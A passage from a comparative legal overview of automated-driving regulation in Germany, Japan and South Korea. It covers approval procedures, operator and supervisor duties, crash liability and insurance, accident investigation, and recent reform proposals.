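The 2022 ordinance is more specific. When the vehicle predicts how the traffic around it will move, it must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. If a driverless shuttle and the car ahead of it are both travelling at 50 km/h and the car brakes that hard, the car stops in 9.6 metres. A shuttle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 19 metres, so it must keep at least 9.4 metres behind the car to avoid hitting it. The ordinance also requires the vehicle to detect animals, while the UN experts were still debating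 in 2026 how to treat them.

### The four permissions

| Permission | Applicant | Who decides | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Manufacturer | KBA | Can this model drive safely without a driver? |
| Operating area | Keeper | Authority named by state law, or the federal motorway company on federally run roads | Can it do so on these roads? |
| Registration | Keeper | Registration office | Does this vehicle have both approvals and insurance? |
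| Passenger transport permit | Service operator | Passenger transport authority | May the operator carry people for money? |

To get an operating permit, the manufacturer submits an operating manual, safety and IT security concepts, a catalogue of test scenarios, and evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that tests can't reproduce. The KBA examines these documents and consults the federal IT security office. It also checks a vehicle that the manufacturer must provide free of charge. It can pass much of the examination to an outside technical service.

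The keeper then draws the **operating area** on a map. The application must explain what the service is for and show that the technical supervisor can reach the vehicle everywhere in the area. The authority must find that the model can manage these roads, that the roads are suitable, and that the service won't add considerable danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic. This last standard depends on the place, whereas the UN texts compare the system with a competent and careful driver anywhere.

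The authority decides in consultation with the municipality. It can attach conditions, including a temporary ban on carrying passengers or goods. If the area crosses a state border, the authorities on both sides decide. The transport ministry published an assessment guide in 2024 to make decisions more uniform, but the guide contains only recommendations.

**Registration** requires the two earlier approvals and liability insurance. The registration office enters the area approval in the vehicle's registration certificate. If the area approval lapses, the keeper must take the vehicle off the road immediately.

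A separate statute governs the **passenger transport permit**. Since 2021 it has had categories for on-demand services, which suit robotaxis better than the rules for fixed bus lines. It also allows temporary exceptions for trials. The operator must have its place of business in Germany.

If Waymo brought its robotaxis to Munich, for example, its vehicle model would need approval from the KBA or under EU law. Its operating area would need approval from the authority Bavaria has designated, which would first consult the city. A motorway route to the airport would also involve the federal motorway company.

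### EU type approval as an alternative first step

Since 2022 an EU regulation has allowed type approval for the driving systems of Level 4 vehicles. It covers passenger and goods transport within a defined area, trips between fixed points, and automated parking. The approval is valid throughout the EU, and the Road Traffic Act now accepts it in place of the German operating permit. The Act also accepts comparable approvals under other rules that apply in Germany. This seems to leave room for approvals under UN Regulation No. 185 from 2027.

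The ordinance doesn't match the Act on this point. Its May 2026 version still requires the keeper to submit the German operating permit, or a foreign one that the KBA has recognised as equivalent, to get an operating area and to register the vehicle. The Act ranks above the ordinance, so authorities will presumably accept an EU approval, but it would be simpler if the ordinance mentioned it.

Under the EU route, manufacturers may also register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year across the EU. The European Commission explained in 2022 that only a few prototypes existed and that small series would let it gather experience quickly. It said it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit was still in place in late May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

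A vehicle with EU approval still needs an approved operating area in Germany. EU law requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is safe in the area for which it was designed, while Germany also requires an authority to approve the actual roads.

### What keeper, supervisor and manufacturer must do

The keeper of a driverless vehicle has more duties than the keeper of an ordinary car. Every day before service, someone must test-drive the vehicle and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. A full inspection is due every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. A fleet of 100 vehicles therefore needs up to 36,500 daily checks, about 400 full inspections and 200 official tests a year. The people responsible must be master mechanics or have an engineering or similar qualification with three years' experience. The keeper must also provide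 the technical supervisor, the control room and the computer systems. A household could hardly manage this, so the rules favour companies with fleets.

The technical supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the vehicle's class. A person with more than three penalty points in the driving register is ineligible, although ordinary drivers keep their licences until they reach eight. Supervisors may use helpers with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The helpers train with the manufacturer every year and take a practical test with simulated breakdowns. Companies consider the required qualifications too high, according to a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering.

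The manufacturer must assess the risks and protect the vehicle against hacking for its whole working life. It must report any manipulation to the authorities at once. The KBA can demand access to software and algorithms, and it must revoke the operating permit if the manufacturer held back important data.

The KBA must consent to any change to an approved vehicle before the change is used. Read strictly, this rule covers every software update. The association of German public transport companies (VDV) wants an exception for updates that only improve comfort and don't affect safety. Such updates can be hard to distinguish from safety-related ones in a large piece of software, but a developer that fixes faults every few weeks needs a quick way to do so.

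### Who pays after a crash

Section 7 makes the keeper liable regardless of fault. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a software failure normally doesn't count as force majeure because it comes from inside the vehicle. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's liability insurer.

The driver is also liable under section 18, unless the driver proves that he or she took proper care. At Level 3, the entries stored under section 63a can help show that the system was driving and had not asked for a takeover, but they can't show whether the driver should have noticed the snow.

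Section 18 does not apply at Level 4 because there is no driver. The technical supervisor is liable only under general tort law, so the victim has to prove that the supervisor negligently broke a duty. The federal government's bill for the 2021 amendment, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, therefore also changed the law on compulsory insurance. The keeper must now insure the technical supervisor as well as the vehicle.

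Section 12 caps the keeper's strict liability at 5 million euros for all deaths and injuries in one event and 1 million for property damage. For automated driving, the Act doubles these caps to 10 million and 2 million. If a driverless shuttle injures three people and their losses come to 12 million euros, strict liability covers 10 million. To recover the remaining 2 million, the victims must prove negligence, for instance in maintenance or supervision, or a product defect.

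The system protects victims well, mainly because it hardly changes anything for them. The insurer's position is less comfortable.

### Recourse and the EU Product Liability Directive

The Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) write that insurers' recourse claims against manufacturers are often slow and often fail, because insurers can't prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the data. The research services rely on a 2025 legal article and don't count cases. Few Level 3 cars have been sold, so there can't have been many cases about automated driving itself, and their statement is better read as a forecast.

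Access to the data is partly a legal problem. At Level 4 the keeper must store thirteen kinds of data, including speed, software version and commands from outside the vehicle, for events such as crashes and near misses. Section 1g lets third parties obtain this data from the keeper if they need it for a claim. But under the ordinance, only the KBA and the responsible authority may use the stored data, and only to check the permits. The Act should prevail, although an unwilling keeper could cite the ordinance to delay an answer. The required data also doesn't include camera recordings, so it may not show why a vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian.

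The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 should make recourse easier. It establishes that software counts as a product, which lawyers had long disputed. It also lightens the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. An insurer can use these rules too if the victim's claim has passed to it.

Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. On 28 May 2026 the German law was still a ministry draft dated September 2025, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so every Drive Pilot car sold until now stays under the old law. If a member state transposes the directive late, a victim can't rely on it directly against a private manufacturer, but courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

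### What runs on German roads

On 27 April 2026 the KBA reported that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, nearly five years after the 2021 amendment. The KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4 functions. About 15 projects were testing buses and shuttles in public transport. One of them, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, finished in early 2026 after 58 months.

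These vehicles run under test permits, which normally last up to four years and can be extended by two years at a time. For driverless functions, a test permit requires a technical supervisor on site. Fischer and Hartmann, of the German Aerospace Center, wrote in November 2025 that all such driving in Germany had so far taken place with a safety driver on board. State authorities had no experience of approving an operating area, and a working group that includes the KBA was drafting a model procedure for them.

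Volkswagen is the German company closest to launching a driverless service. In June 2025 its subsidiary MOIA, which develops on-demand transport, presented a production version of the ID. Buzz AD, a driverless electric van, along with software to run a fleet. Volkswagen and Mercedes aimed to launch robotaxis for business customers in Germany in 2026.

### Did the procedure slow deployment?

In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, the digital industry association Bitkom calls for a single body such as the KBA to approve all operating areas. Bitkom also objects that adding neighbouring streets to an area can amount to a new approval and require changes to all the registration documents. The objection is plausible, because each vehicle's certificate names the area approval and its date, so adding one street could require new papers for a fleet of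 200 vehicles. The Fraunhofer study found that companies feared that procedures would differ between states.

These complaints are about the approval of operating areas, a stage nobody had reached by late April 2026. A keeper can't apply without an approved model, and no model had an operating permit. The approval process therefore can't have delayed a finished vehicle, although the prospect of negotiating with up to sixteen states may have discouraged investment. Steininger thought a purely national law would do less harm at Level 4 than at Level 3, because a transport service can earn money in one country while a car model needs buyers in many.

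The lack of a finished vehicle explains more. MOIA presented its production version four years after the 2021 amendment, and the EU limit of 1,500 vehicles gave manufacturers little reason to hurry. The VDV, whose members run the buses, considers regular driverless service possible in principle under current law and asks for changes in the details. Its view carries some weight because its members would benefit from looser rules.

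The defence is that Germany wanted proof in stages. The 2021 bill partly supports this, because under it operation would begin in defined areas. But its declared aim was to move from testing to regular operation, and the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022) again named regular operation as the goal. An approved area with a few driverless vehicles and a temporary ban on passengers would be such a first stage. Tests with a safety driver can't show how the vehicle and the technical supervisor cope when nobody on board can step in.

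In 2026 parliament made testing easier by allowing the KBA to exempt test vehicles from the general vehicle licensing regulations as well. It did not change the ordinance's rules on operating areas or software updates. These rules will matter more once a manufacturer has a permit, because a growing service has to keep adding streets and updating its software.

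## Japan: the 2019 and 2022 laws on Level 3 and Level 4

Japan regulated automated driving by amending two existing laws. The Road Transport Vehicle Act, which the transport ministry administers, covers the design and equipment of vehicles. The Road Traffic Act, which the police administer, covers how people use the roads. Parliament amended both in 2019, which made Level 3 legal from April 2020. In April 2022 it amended the Road Traffic Act again to allow Level 4 from April 2023.

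Japan's ordinary motor vehicle laws also apply to automated vehicles (City-Yuwa Partners, *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan*, 2025). Four of these laws matter here, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Statute | Who administers it | What it decides for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Road Transport Vehicle Act | Transport ministry | Whether the system is safe, and under which conditions it may drive |
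| Road Traffic Act | Police and prefectural public safety commissions | What a Level 3 driver must do, and whether a Level 4 service may run |
| Road Transportation Act | Transport ministry | Who may carry passengers for money |
| Automobile Liability Security Act | Transport ministry | Who compensates injured people, and how much insurance is compulsory |

### The device and its conditions

The Vehicle Act regulates an "automated driving device", made up of sensors, computers and programs. According to the Japanese news report *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (日本時事新聞, 2026), article 41 requires the device to replace all of a person's perception, prediction, judgement and control while it operates under conditions the transport minister sets for it. The device must also keep a record of its operation.

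The operating conditions are part of the approval and are legally binding. If the minister has approved a device only for dry expressways, a driver who leaves it on in heavy rain breaks the law, even if the device works well.

The safety standard itself is short. While it is working, the device must not endanger other traffic and must keep the occupants safe. The ministry added a guideline for Level 4 services in June 2024. 交通政策審議会's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by the ministry's advisory council, proposed building the revised guideline on four principles:

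- the vehicle obeys traffic law;
- it causes no accident as long as others obey the law too;
- when others break the law, it still avoids accidents as far as possible;
- when it can't avoid a collision, it reduces the harm as far as possible.

If a cyclist rides through a red light and the vehicle hits him, the third principle applies, and its application depends on what "as far as possible" means. The council uses the competent and careful human driver of the UN texts as its benchmark. It wants to define that driver more precisely and test vehicles in a set of risky situations, in simulation and on a track. A government project has already prepared 58 basic scenarios.

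### Level 3: permission to look away

The Road Traffic Act counts using the automated driving device as driving, so the person behind the wheel still needs a licence, must be sober and has a driver's duties after a crash. The Act lifts only the ban on holding a phone or watching a screen, and only while the car has no defect, the operating conditions are met, and the driver can notice at once if either changes and take control, which means the driver may not sleep.

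The 2021 Honda Legend shows how narrow the conditions can be. Its automated driving system could start only in congested expressway traffic below about 30 km/h, and had to return control to the driver above about 50 km/h. Honda planned only 100 of the cars and ended production of the Legend within about a year.

Japanese carmakers have since turned to driver assistance, much as Mercedes and BMW did. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan* that the carmakers plan to sell cars from the 2027 financial year that use AI to drive largely by themselves. These are Level 2 systems, so the Level 3 rules don't apply. The transport ministry plans to introduce a quality mark for such cars by the end of 2026, partly because it hopes the cars will prevent accidents by elderly drivers.

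### Level 4: the permit and the supervisor

The Road Traffic Act calls Level 4 driving "specified automated operation". The service operator needs a permit from the prefectural public safety commission, a civilian body that oversees the local police.

The operator must file a plan that names the vehicle model, the device and its conditions, the route or area, the days and hours of service, and the staff and equipment. In October 2022 the National Police Agency issued draft rules on these details, including requirements for personnel and remote monitoring systems, according to Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, a Tokyo law firm.

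The commission may grant the permit only if all of the following are true:

1. The vehicle can operate without a driver.
2. The plan stays within the device's operating conditions.
3. The operator can carry out its duties.
4. The service won't seriously obstruct other traffic.
5. The service carries people or goods and benefits local residents.

Before deciding, the commission must ask the transport ministry about the first two conditions and the mayor of each municipality on the route about the fifth. The mayors give opinions but have no veto. The fifth condition is unusual because the commission could refuse a safe service that does nothing for the town. It also leaves no obvious way under the Act for a household to use its own Level 4 car.

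The operator must appoint a supervisor, whom the Act calls the "specified automated operation supervisor", to ride in the vehicle or sit at a remote monitoring station. Supervisors must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the operation at once if it doesn't. They must also respond when a police officer directs traffic. After a crash, a supervisor at a remote station calls the ambulance and the police and sends staff to the scene. Supervisors don't need a driving licence because they don't drive, whereas their German counterparts need a licence and a technical qualification.

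A German supervisor can also approve a manoeuvre that gets a vehicle past a parked van, a role the Japanese Act does not spell out. In the 2025 financial year the National Police Agency therefore studied "remote support", in which a person at a distance gives a stuck vehicle information or advice to help it continue. According to the government's plan for new transport services, *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (デジタル社会推進会議, 2026), the agency has settled the general direction for remote support, including conditions and limits.

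An operator with a permit from the commission still needs a separate licence under the Road Transportation Act to charge fares. A bus or taxi company must appoint someone to handle a driver's duties other than driving, such as helping passengers after an accident. This person may also work remotely if cameras show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings.

In March 2025 the ministry clarified how a licensed taxi company can hire another firm to run the vehicles. That firm must hold the commission's permit or appear in the approved plan, and it must report to the taxi company every day. The taxi company remains responsible to the passengers and the authorities.

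### Eiheiji: the first service and its collision

Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, received the first Level 4 permit in spring 2023. Small electric carts carry passengers along about two kilometres of a former railway line, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. They follow a buried cable at up to 12 km/h, and one person can watch three of them from a control room. The government had wanted driverless services in limited areas by 2020, according to *Rules for the development of automated driving* (Matsumura, 2019).

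On 29 October 2023 a cart carrying passengers hit a parked bicycle at the edge of the path. Nobody was hurt, and the operator suspended the service. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which had led the cart's development, traced the collision to the image recognition software, which had not recognised the riderless bicycle as an obstacle because its training data contained too few similar images. A cart braking gently from top speed, at 2 metres per second squared, stops in less than three metres, so even late recognition might have prevented the collision. The developers added training data, and the service resumed in March 2024.

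Even a very easy route did not prevent the vehicle from having trouble with an ordinary object. Conditions under the Vehicle Act could limit the carts to a quiet path at walking or cycling speeds, but they could not cover everything people leave on a path. The inquiry also depended on the institution that had helped build the system. The institution's explanation is plausible and led to a clear repair, but no independent body with legal powers had checked it.

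By May 2026 commissions had granted twelve permits, including in Osaka, Tokyo's Ota ward and Matsuyama, where Japan's first Level 4 scheduled bus started in December 2024. Japan was well ahead of Germany, where no model had an operating permit in late April. But the Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議) admits that most Japanese projects are still short trials or cover small areas. In Hitachi, which has the longest route, the supervisor rides on the bus, so the service doesn't yet reduce staffing.

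The roadmap attributes the slow progress to technology, money and mobile reception. In many of the 13 regions that the government selected for special support, people still have to take over to turn right at junctions (across oncoming traffic in Japan), pass parked cars or deal with bicycles. Driverless vehicles also cost more to run than ordinary ones. These problems make the target of 10,000 vehicles by the 2030 financial year very ambitious.

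The ministries that wrote the roadmap also run the permit procedure, so they are unlikely to blame it. By contrast, Hiroshi Nakatsuka, the new minister for regulatory reform, promised in an interview with Jiji Press to speed up deployment by removing various restrictions, although the article, *New Japan Minister Seeks Early Spread of Self-Driving Tech* (2026), doesn't name any. A government council on deregulation aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

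### Compensation: the keeper pays first

The Automobile Liability Security Act makes the person who operates a vehicle for their own benefit liable for deaths and injuries. This is the Japanese equivalent of the German keeper. To escape liability, the keeper must prove three things:

- the keeper and the driver took proper care;
- the victim or some other third party was at fault;
- the vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

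In practice hardly anyone manages this, which is why lawyers speak of near-strict liability. Automation makes it even harder because a software failure counts as a vehicle malfunction under the third condition, so the keeper has to pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

The Act covers only personal injury. Someone seeking compensation for a damaged car or fence must prove fault under general tort law, which is difficult when nobody was driving. German keeper liability also covers property damage.

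Compulsory insurance pays each victim up to 30 million yen for a death, 40 million for the most severe permanent disability and 1.2 million for other injuries. If a driverless bus breaks a pedestrian's leg and the medical bills and lost wages come to 5 million yen, compulsory insurance pays 1.2 million and the keeper owes the other 3.8 million, which voluntary insurance normally covers.

In March 2018, a transport ministry study group recommended keeping this system as long as vehicles from Level 0 to Level 4 share the roads. This was mainly because owners and transport companies still control and benefit from the vehicle's operation, and because victims get their money quickly when there is one obvious person to claim from. The Jakarta Post's *Car owners to be responsible for self-driving accidents* (2018) summarised the result as owner liability in principle, with the manufacturer responsible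 where the system clearly malfunctions.

These two statements are consistent because the insurer can seek recourse against the manufacturer, although the study group created no new claim for this purpose. It suggested that insurers use recall information and data from vehicle recorders, and agree with manufacturers on ways to cooperate. The law therefore protects the victim, but an insurer seeking recourse depends partly on the manufacturer's willingness to cooperate.

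Recourse is harder still when one company builds the car and another writes the software. Japan's Product Liability Act covers movable goods, so a car with faulty software can be a defective product, but software alone cannot. An insurer can use the Act against the carmaker but would generally have to prove negligence to recover from a separate software developer.

The study group compared a hacked car with a stolen one, because the owner has lost control of the car in both cases. Victims can turn to the government compensation programme, which also pays when a driver flees or has no insurance. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) describes two exceptions. The manufacturer may ultimately be responsible if a defect in the driving system made the attack possible, and the owner may be liable if they neglected necessary security measures. An owner who ignored security updates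 for a year could therefore be liable for a crash caused by a hacker.

Several companies may run one robotaxi service together, and the 2018 study had not considered which of them would be the keeper. In 2025 the Transport Policy Council (交通政策審議会) concluded that the licensed taxi company is the keeper, even if it hires a technology company to run the vehicles. The contractor normally is not, because its position resembles that of an employed driver, and passengers never are. If the contractor forgets to update the maps, the taxi company can't claim to have taken proper care. A vehicle that becomes unsafe when it loses its data connection may also count as defective.

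This is simple for victims, who can look for the company with the taxi licence. It may be harder on a small taxi company that relies on a foreign developer's software and can't inspect it. The ministry's model for these contracts helps slightly. Where both companies are liable to a victim, the contract must make them jointly liable, and the taxi company may recover money from a contractor that caused the loss.

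### Prosecution or explanation

Criminal law has changed less than the rest. Japan prosecutes individuals for negligently causing death or injury, which requires a failure to take care. At Level 4 there is no driver, so the suspects could be the supervisor, the maintenance staff or the engineers.

In 2021 an automated shuttle caused a minor collision in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Olympics. A speaker at a government working group later cited it as an example of the risk companies face. According to the record of the group's first meeting, the Digital Agency's *Study of Approaches to Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, people in the industry could not predict who would be held responsible and were afraid to take part.

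Engineers who fear prison may keep quiet about mistakes, which others will then repeat, but limiting prosecutions could let a company put a careless product on the road without anyone being held personally responsible. In its May 2024 report, the working group aimed to make legal responsibility more predictable but did not exempt developers. The Justice Ministry was still responsible for examining the question as of November 2025, according to a transport ministry official's presentation, *自動運転の普及・拡大に向けた取組みについて* (家邉, 2025).

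The debate about investigating accidents has led to a more definite plan. A private foundation, the Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis, currently investigates crashes of automated vehicles, but it can only ask people to cooperate. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, and some of those involved, including on the victim's side, had not given it enough information.

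Japan's Council for Transport Policy (交通政策審議会) wants a body like the Japan Transport Safety Board to take over the investigation of automated-driving crashes. The board investigates air, rail and shipping accidents, can demand reports and physical evidence, and doesn't assign blame. The body investigating automated driving would examine crashes at Level 3 and above if the system was driving at the time or until just before the impact. It would cover deaths, serious injuries and crashes that could easily have caused them, such as a vehicle overturning or catching fire. It would also examine dangerous traffic violations, such as running a red light, even without a crash.

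The collision in Eiheiji would probably have been too minor. The ministry would collect data on such cases and on near misses, and publish an analysis.

Foreign companies are another difficulty, since the people who understand the software may work in California or Shenzhen. The council proposes to reach these companies through their Japanese partners, such as the importer or the taxi company. How well this works will depend on the contract between the foreign company and its partner. An independent inquiry also doesn't completely remove the fear of prosecution. Japanese prosecutors have used the board's published reports in court in aviation cases, and an engineer who knows this may still prefer to say little.

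### The proposals of late 2026

On 19 November 2026 the transport ministry published draft standards for vehicles without a driver's seat. Until now, a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals has needed individual exemptions from rules that assume a driver. The steering standard, for example, protects the driver from injury in a crash, and the mirror standard requires a view from the driver's seat.

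The draft creates a new category for vehicles that can't exceed 6 km/h unless the automated driving device is in use, which is presumably fast enough to move them around a depot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry divides the category into type 1 vehicles, which carry people, and type 2 vehicles, which don't. The ministry would therefore exempt type 2 from rules on seats and seat belts. The categories follow new UN definitions, and Japan helped to lead the UN work as a vice-chair of WP.29. Comments close on 19 December, and the new categories are due to take effect on 27 December.

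The same package brings UN Regulation No. 185 into Japanese law from 30 January 2027. Japan would then treat a driving system with a UN approval as if the ministry had approved it. Applicants for operating conditions would have to show that they meet the Regulation's requirements on safety management and monitoring after sale, or equivalent requirements if they use another route. The service operator would still need a permit from the public safety commission.

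The transport ministry also plans a bill for the parliamentary session that opens in January 2027, according to IT之家's *消息称日本拟修订《道路交通法》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Nikkei Asia. Companies that develop driving systems would share the duty to recall vehicles, which now falls on the carmaker. The change would mainly concern Level 4. Sharing the duty makes sense when the carmaker can't quickly find the cause of a software fault, and partnerships between carmakers and developers are becoming common. Toyota is working with Waymo, and Nissan with the British company Wayve. Waymo, the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu plan to have about 100 driverless taxis in Tokyo during 2027.

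The report says the bill would amend the Road Traffic Act, but it probably means the Road Transport Vehicle Act. The police, not the transport ministry, administer the Road Traffic Act. 交通政策審議会's *自動運転等先進技術に係る制度整備小委員会報告書* (2019), which prepared the 2019 reform, covered recalls alongside type approval and inspection. An expert's presentation in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules* likewise placed the manufacturer's responsibility under the Road Transport Vehicle Act and the driver's under the Road Traffic Act. The bill's text will show which act it amends.

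The government also plans to let the Transport Safety Board investigate accidents involving automated vehicles. This would require amending the board's founding statute, which defines its powers.

A recall duty would require a developer to repair its software, but would not by itself give an insurer a claim for the money it paid to a victim. A recall could still help the insurer recover that money, because a developer that recalls its software for failing to recognise bicycles has largely admitted the defect.

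## South Korea: self-certification, insurer recourse and Level 4 permits

South Korea's self-certification rule is in Article 30 of the Motor Vehicle Management Act, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute has translated into English. In 2019 manufacturers had no international standard for certifying a car that drives itself, so the transport ministry wrote its own for Level 3. Level 4 had no standard either, but for those cars parliament chose government certification before sale, which is closer to German and Japanese practice than to South Korea's usual self-certification.

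A general switch to type approval would have been difficult. It could have conflicted with two agreements with the United States, a 1988 memorandum on foreign vehicles and the 2011 free trade agreement. Officials would also have had to decide which cars count as "autonomous", since only those would need approval. But the trade agreement allows exceptions for road safety, and South Korea already checks a few parts, such as pressure-resistant containers, before sale.

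| Statute | What it decides for automated driving | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Motor Vehicle Management Act | Safety standards, self-certification, test permits | Test permits, 2015 |
| Autonomous Vehicle Act | Pilot zones, and Level 4 vehicles for businesses | In force May 2020, Level 4 part from March 2025 |
| Road Traffic Act | What a person using the system must do | April 2022 |
| Automobile Accident Compensation Act | Who pays the victim, and who can recover the money | October 2020 |

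### Level 3: a standard before the cars

The ministry announced its Level 3 standards on 5 January 2020 and called them the world's first. Lee reported in *From July, Autonomous Vehicles Will Be Available for Purchase* that sales could start that July. The standards cover a car that keeps its lane without the driver's hands on the wheel and asks the driver to take over in situations such as unexpected road works. WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 157 five months after the announcement, so Korean manufacturers briefly had a national standard to certify against before there was an international one.

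In April 2022, almost two years after sales became possible, the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim (2022) was still expecting the first Level 3 passenger cars later that year. Its paper, *도로교통법 개정과 그 시사점*, discusses an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that took effect on 20 April 2022. Since then, using an automated driving system has counted as driving, as it does in Germany and Japan. The amendment also gave drivers of such cars specific duties and set penalties for breaching them.

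Korean law doesn't use the SAE levels. The Autonomous Vehicle Act distinguishes a "fully" autonomous vehicle, which needs no intervention by a driver or passenger, from a "partially" autonomous one, which does. The ministry treats the second category as Level 3, but the Act's examples of intervention include continuous monitoring by the driver, which the SAE table places at Level 2. To count as autonomous, a vehicle must be able to drive without human operation. This probably excludes most driver assistance, but it is still arguable whether a Level 2 system that does nearly all the driving would qualify.

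### Test permits and pilot zones

A vehicle that meets no existing standard can go on the road with a temporary operation permit. The 2015 amendment created these permits for testing and research.

The ministry's rules divide test vehicles by their controls and occupants. Types A and B carry a test driver, but only type A has a steering wheel and pedals. Type C carries goods or does special work and has no room for people. Yet the general conditions for a permit required a device that lets the driver switch the system off at any time. The law professor Park Kyoung-Shin concluded in *완전자율주행자동차의 운행 안전성 보장 제고 방안* (2023) that the permits presupposed a driver. Type C vehicles were therefore legal as a category, but had no detailed operating rules.

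Test permits don't allow a company to run a business, but the Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2020 lets the authorities designate pilot zones where companies can carry passengers or freight for money. The Act also allows exemptions from vehicle safety and road facility standards in these zones. Companies must buy insurance. They may use anonymised personal data, such as camera images of passers-by, without complying with the privacy statutes that would otherwise apply.

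One of the services is a bus in rural Hadong County. According to a presentation by its developer, Autonomous a2z (2025), it charges fares and makes twelve trips a day round a 6.7 km route through the town.

For the first six years only the transport minister could designate a zone. Mayors and provincial governors applied, and a national committee examined each request. Critics said this was too slow for regions and companies. On 26 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets mayors and governors designate zones themselves, according to 아이뉴스24's *엄태영 의원 “지역 주도 자율주행차 시대 열려”* (2026). They can set up local committees to decide whether to create, change or close a zone.

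German industry wants the opposite, a single federal body to approve operating areas, because it fears different procedures in sixteen states. The two demands are compatible. A Korean governor knows the local streets and can act faster than a ministry, but a company operating in five provinces may soon face five committees. Governors also want investment in their regions, which could make them generous with approvals. The national government keeps control of the vehicles, since vehicles in a zone still need a permit.

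### The July 2026 guideline: 15,000 kilometres

On 7 July 2026 the ministry published the conditions for a test permit without anyone in the vehicle. It did so before writing the new UN rules into Korean law, so that companies could start driverless tests in the meantime. 박효주 (2026), in *레벨4 자율주행차 기준 마련…상용화 준비 속도*, lists the main ones:

- The vehicle must have covered at least 15,000 km in trials.
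- The test driver may have taken over at most once per 160 km.
- A control centre must monitor the vehicle and the traffic around it in real time.
- The driving system must have a backup, and an emergency brake must work independently of it.
- Passengers must have a way to stop the vehicle.

The vehicle must switch on its hazard lights and stop safely if something fails or it leaves its operating conditions. The company must be able to move it out of the way, by remote support or by sending staff.

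Companies can combine the mileage of up to five vehicles if the driving system and specifications are identical and each vehicle has covered at least 3,000 km. Five vehicles that each drive 100 km a day would reach the required total in a month. A single bus on the Hadong route, at about 80 km a day, would need roughly six months. ZDNet Korea's report *무인 자율차 출시하려면 1만5천km 이상 실증 주행해야* (주, 2026) describes the mileage as a mandatory condition for the permit.

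These numbers are easy to check, unlike the UN phrase "competent and careful", but they provide little information about crashes. Driving 15,000 km without a crash shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system crashes less than about once per 5,000 km (the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the distance). A person who drove 10,000 km a year at that rate would crash twice a year. Proving that a system is as safe as a careful person takes far more driving, or other evidence.

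The takeover limit allows 93 interventions over the 15,000 km. The number recorded depends partly on the route and the test driver. A nervous driver takes over early and makes a good system look worse, while a driver who knows the limit may wait too long. The guideline makes more sense as a minimum for careful testing, with the control centre and the separate brake as the main protection, than as proof that a vehicle is ready for paying passengers.

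The largest trial is in Gwangju, a city in the south-west. In its plan for the trial, *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), the transport ministry admits that South Korea set the first Level 3 standards but reacted late to the shift towards AI-based driving and is not globally competitive. The plan therefore offers companies, among other things, a whole city to test in and large amounts of training data. The trial began on 30 November 2026 in residential and commercial districts, with test drivers on board. It should have about 120 vehicles by the end of the year and 200 by February 2027. The ministry aims for tests without anyone on board in 2028.

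### Level 4 vehicles for businesses

A test permit doesn't allow a manufacturer to sell a vehicle. For Level 4, the National Assembly added a new chapter to the Autonomous Vehicle Act in March 2024, and it took effect on 20 March 2025. Under its published text (2024), the manufacturer needs a performance certification for the vehicle, and whoever wants to operate the vehicle then needs an approval of conformity. The Act also allows both to be revoked, requires manufacturers to correct defects, and forbids unauthorised changes to the driving system. A presidential decree with the licensing procedures followed on 30 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Enforcement Decree enabling licensing procedures for commercial deployment*.

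The certification covers the vehicle's structure, equipment and performance. It takes the place of a Level 4 safety standard, so a manufacturer can sell a certified vehicle before South Korea sets that standard, according to Asia Economy's *Autonomous A2Z to Sell World's First Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Next Year*. Only public bodies, public transport companies and freight companies may buy the vehicles, and they may use them only for public transport and logistics. Like the German rules for keepers and the Japanese operating permit, this limits Level 4 to organisations that can maintain and supervise a fleet.

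The vehicles could also run only in the pilot zones, which was a practical problem because the nearest depot or charging station may be outside the zone. In October 2026 the government announced that vehicles may leave the zone to charge or return to the depot. It also announced that businesses would be able to buy the vehicles from the second half of 2027, according to 뉴스핌's *자율주행차 상용판매, 내년 하반기부터 가능…자율차 데이터 보안 강화* (2026).

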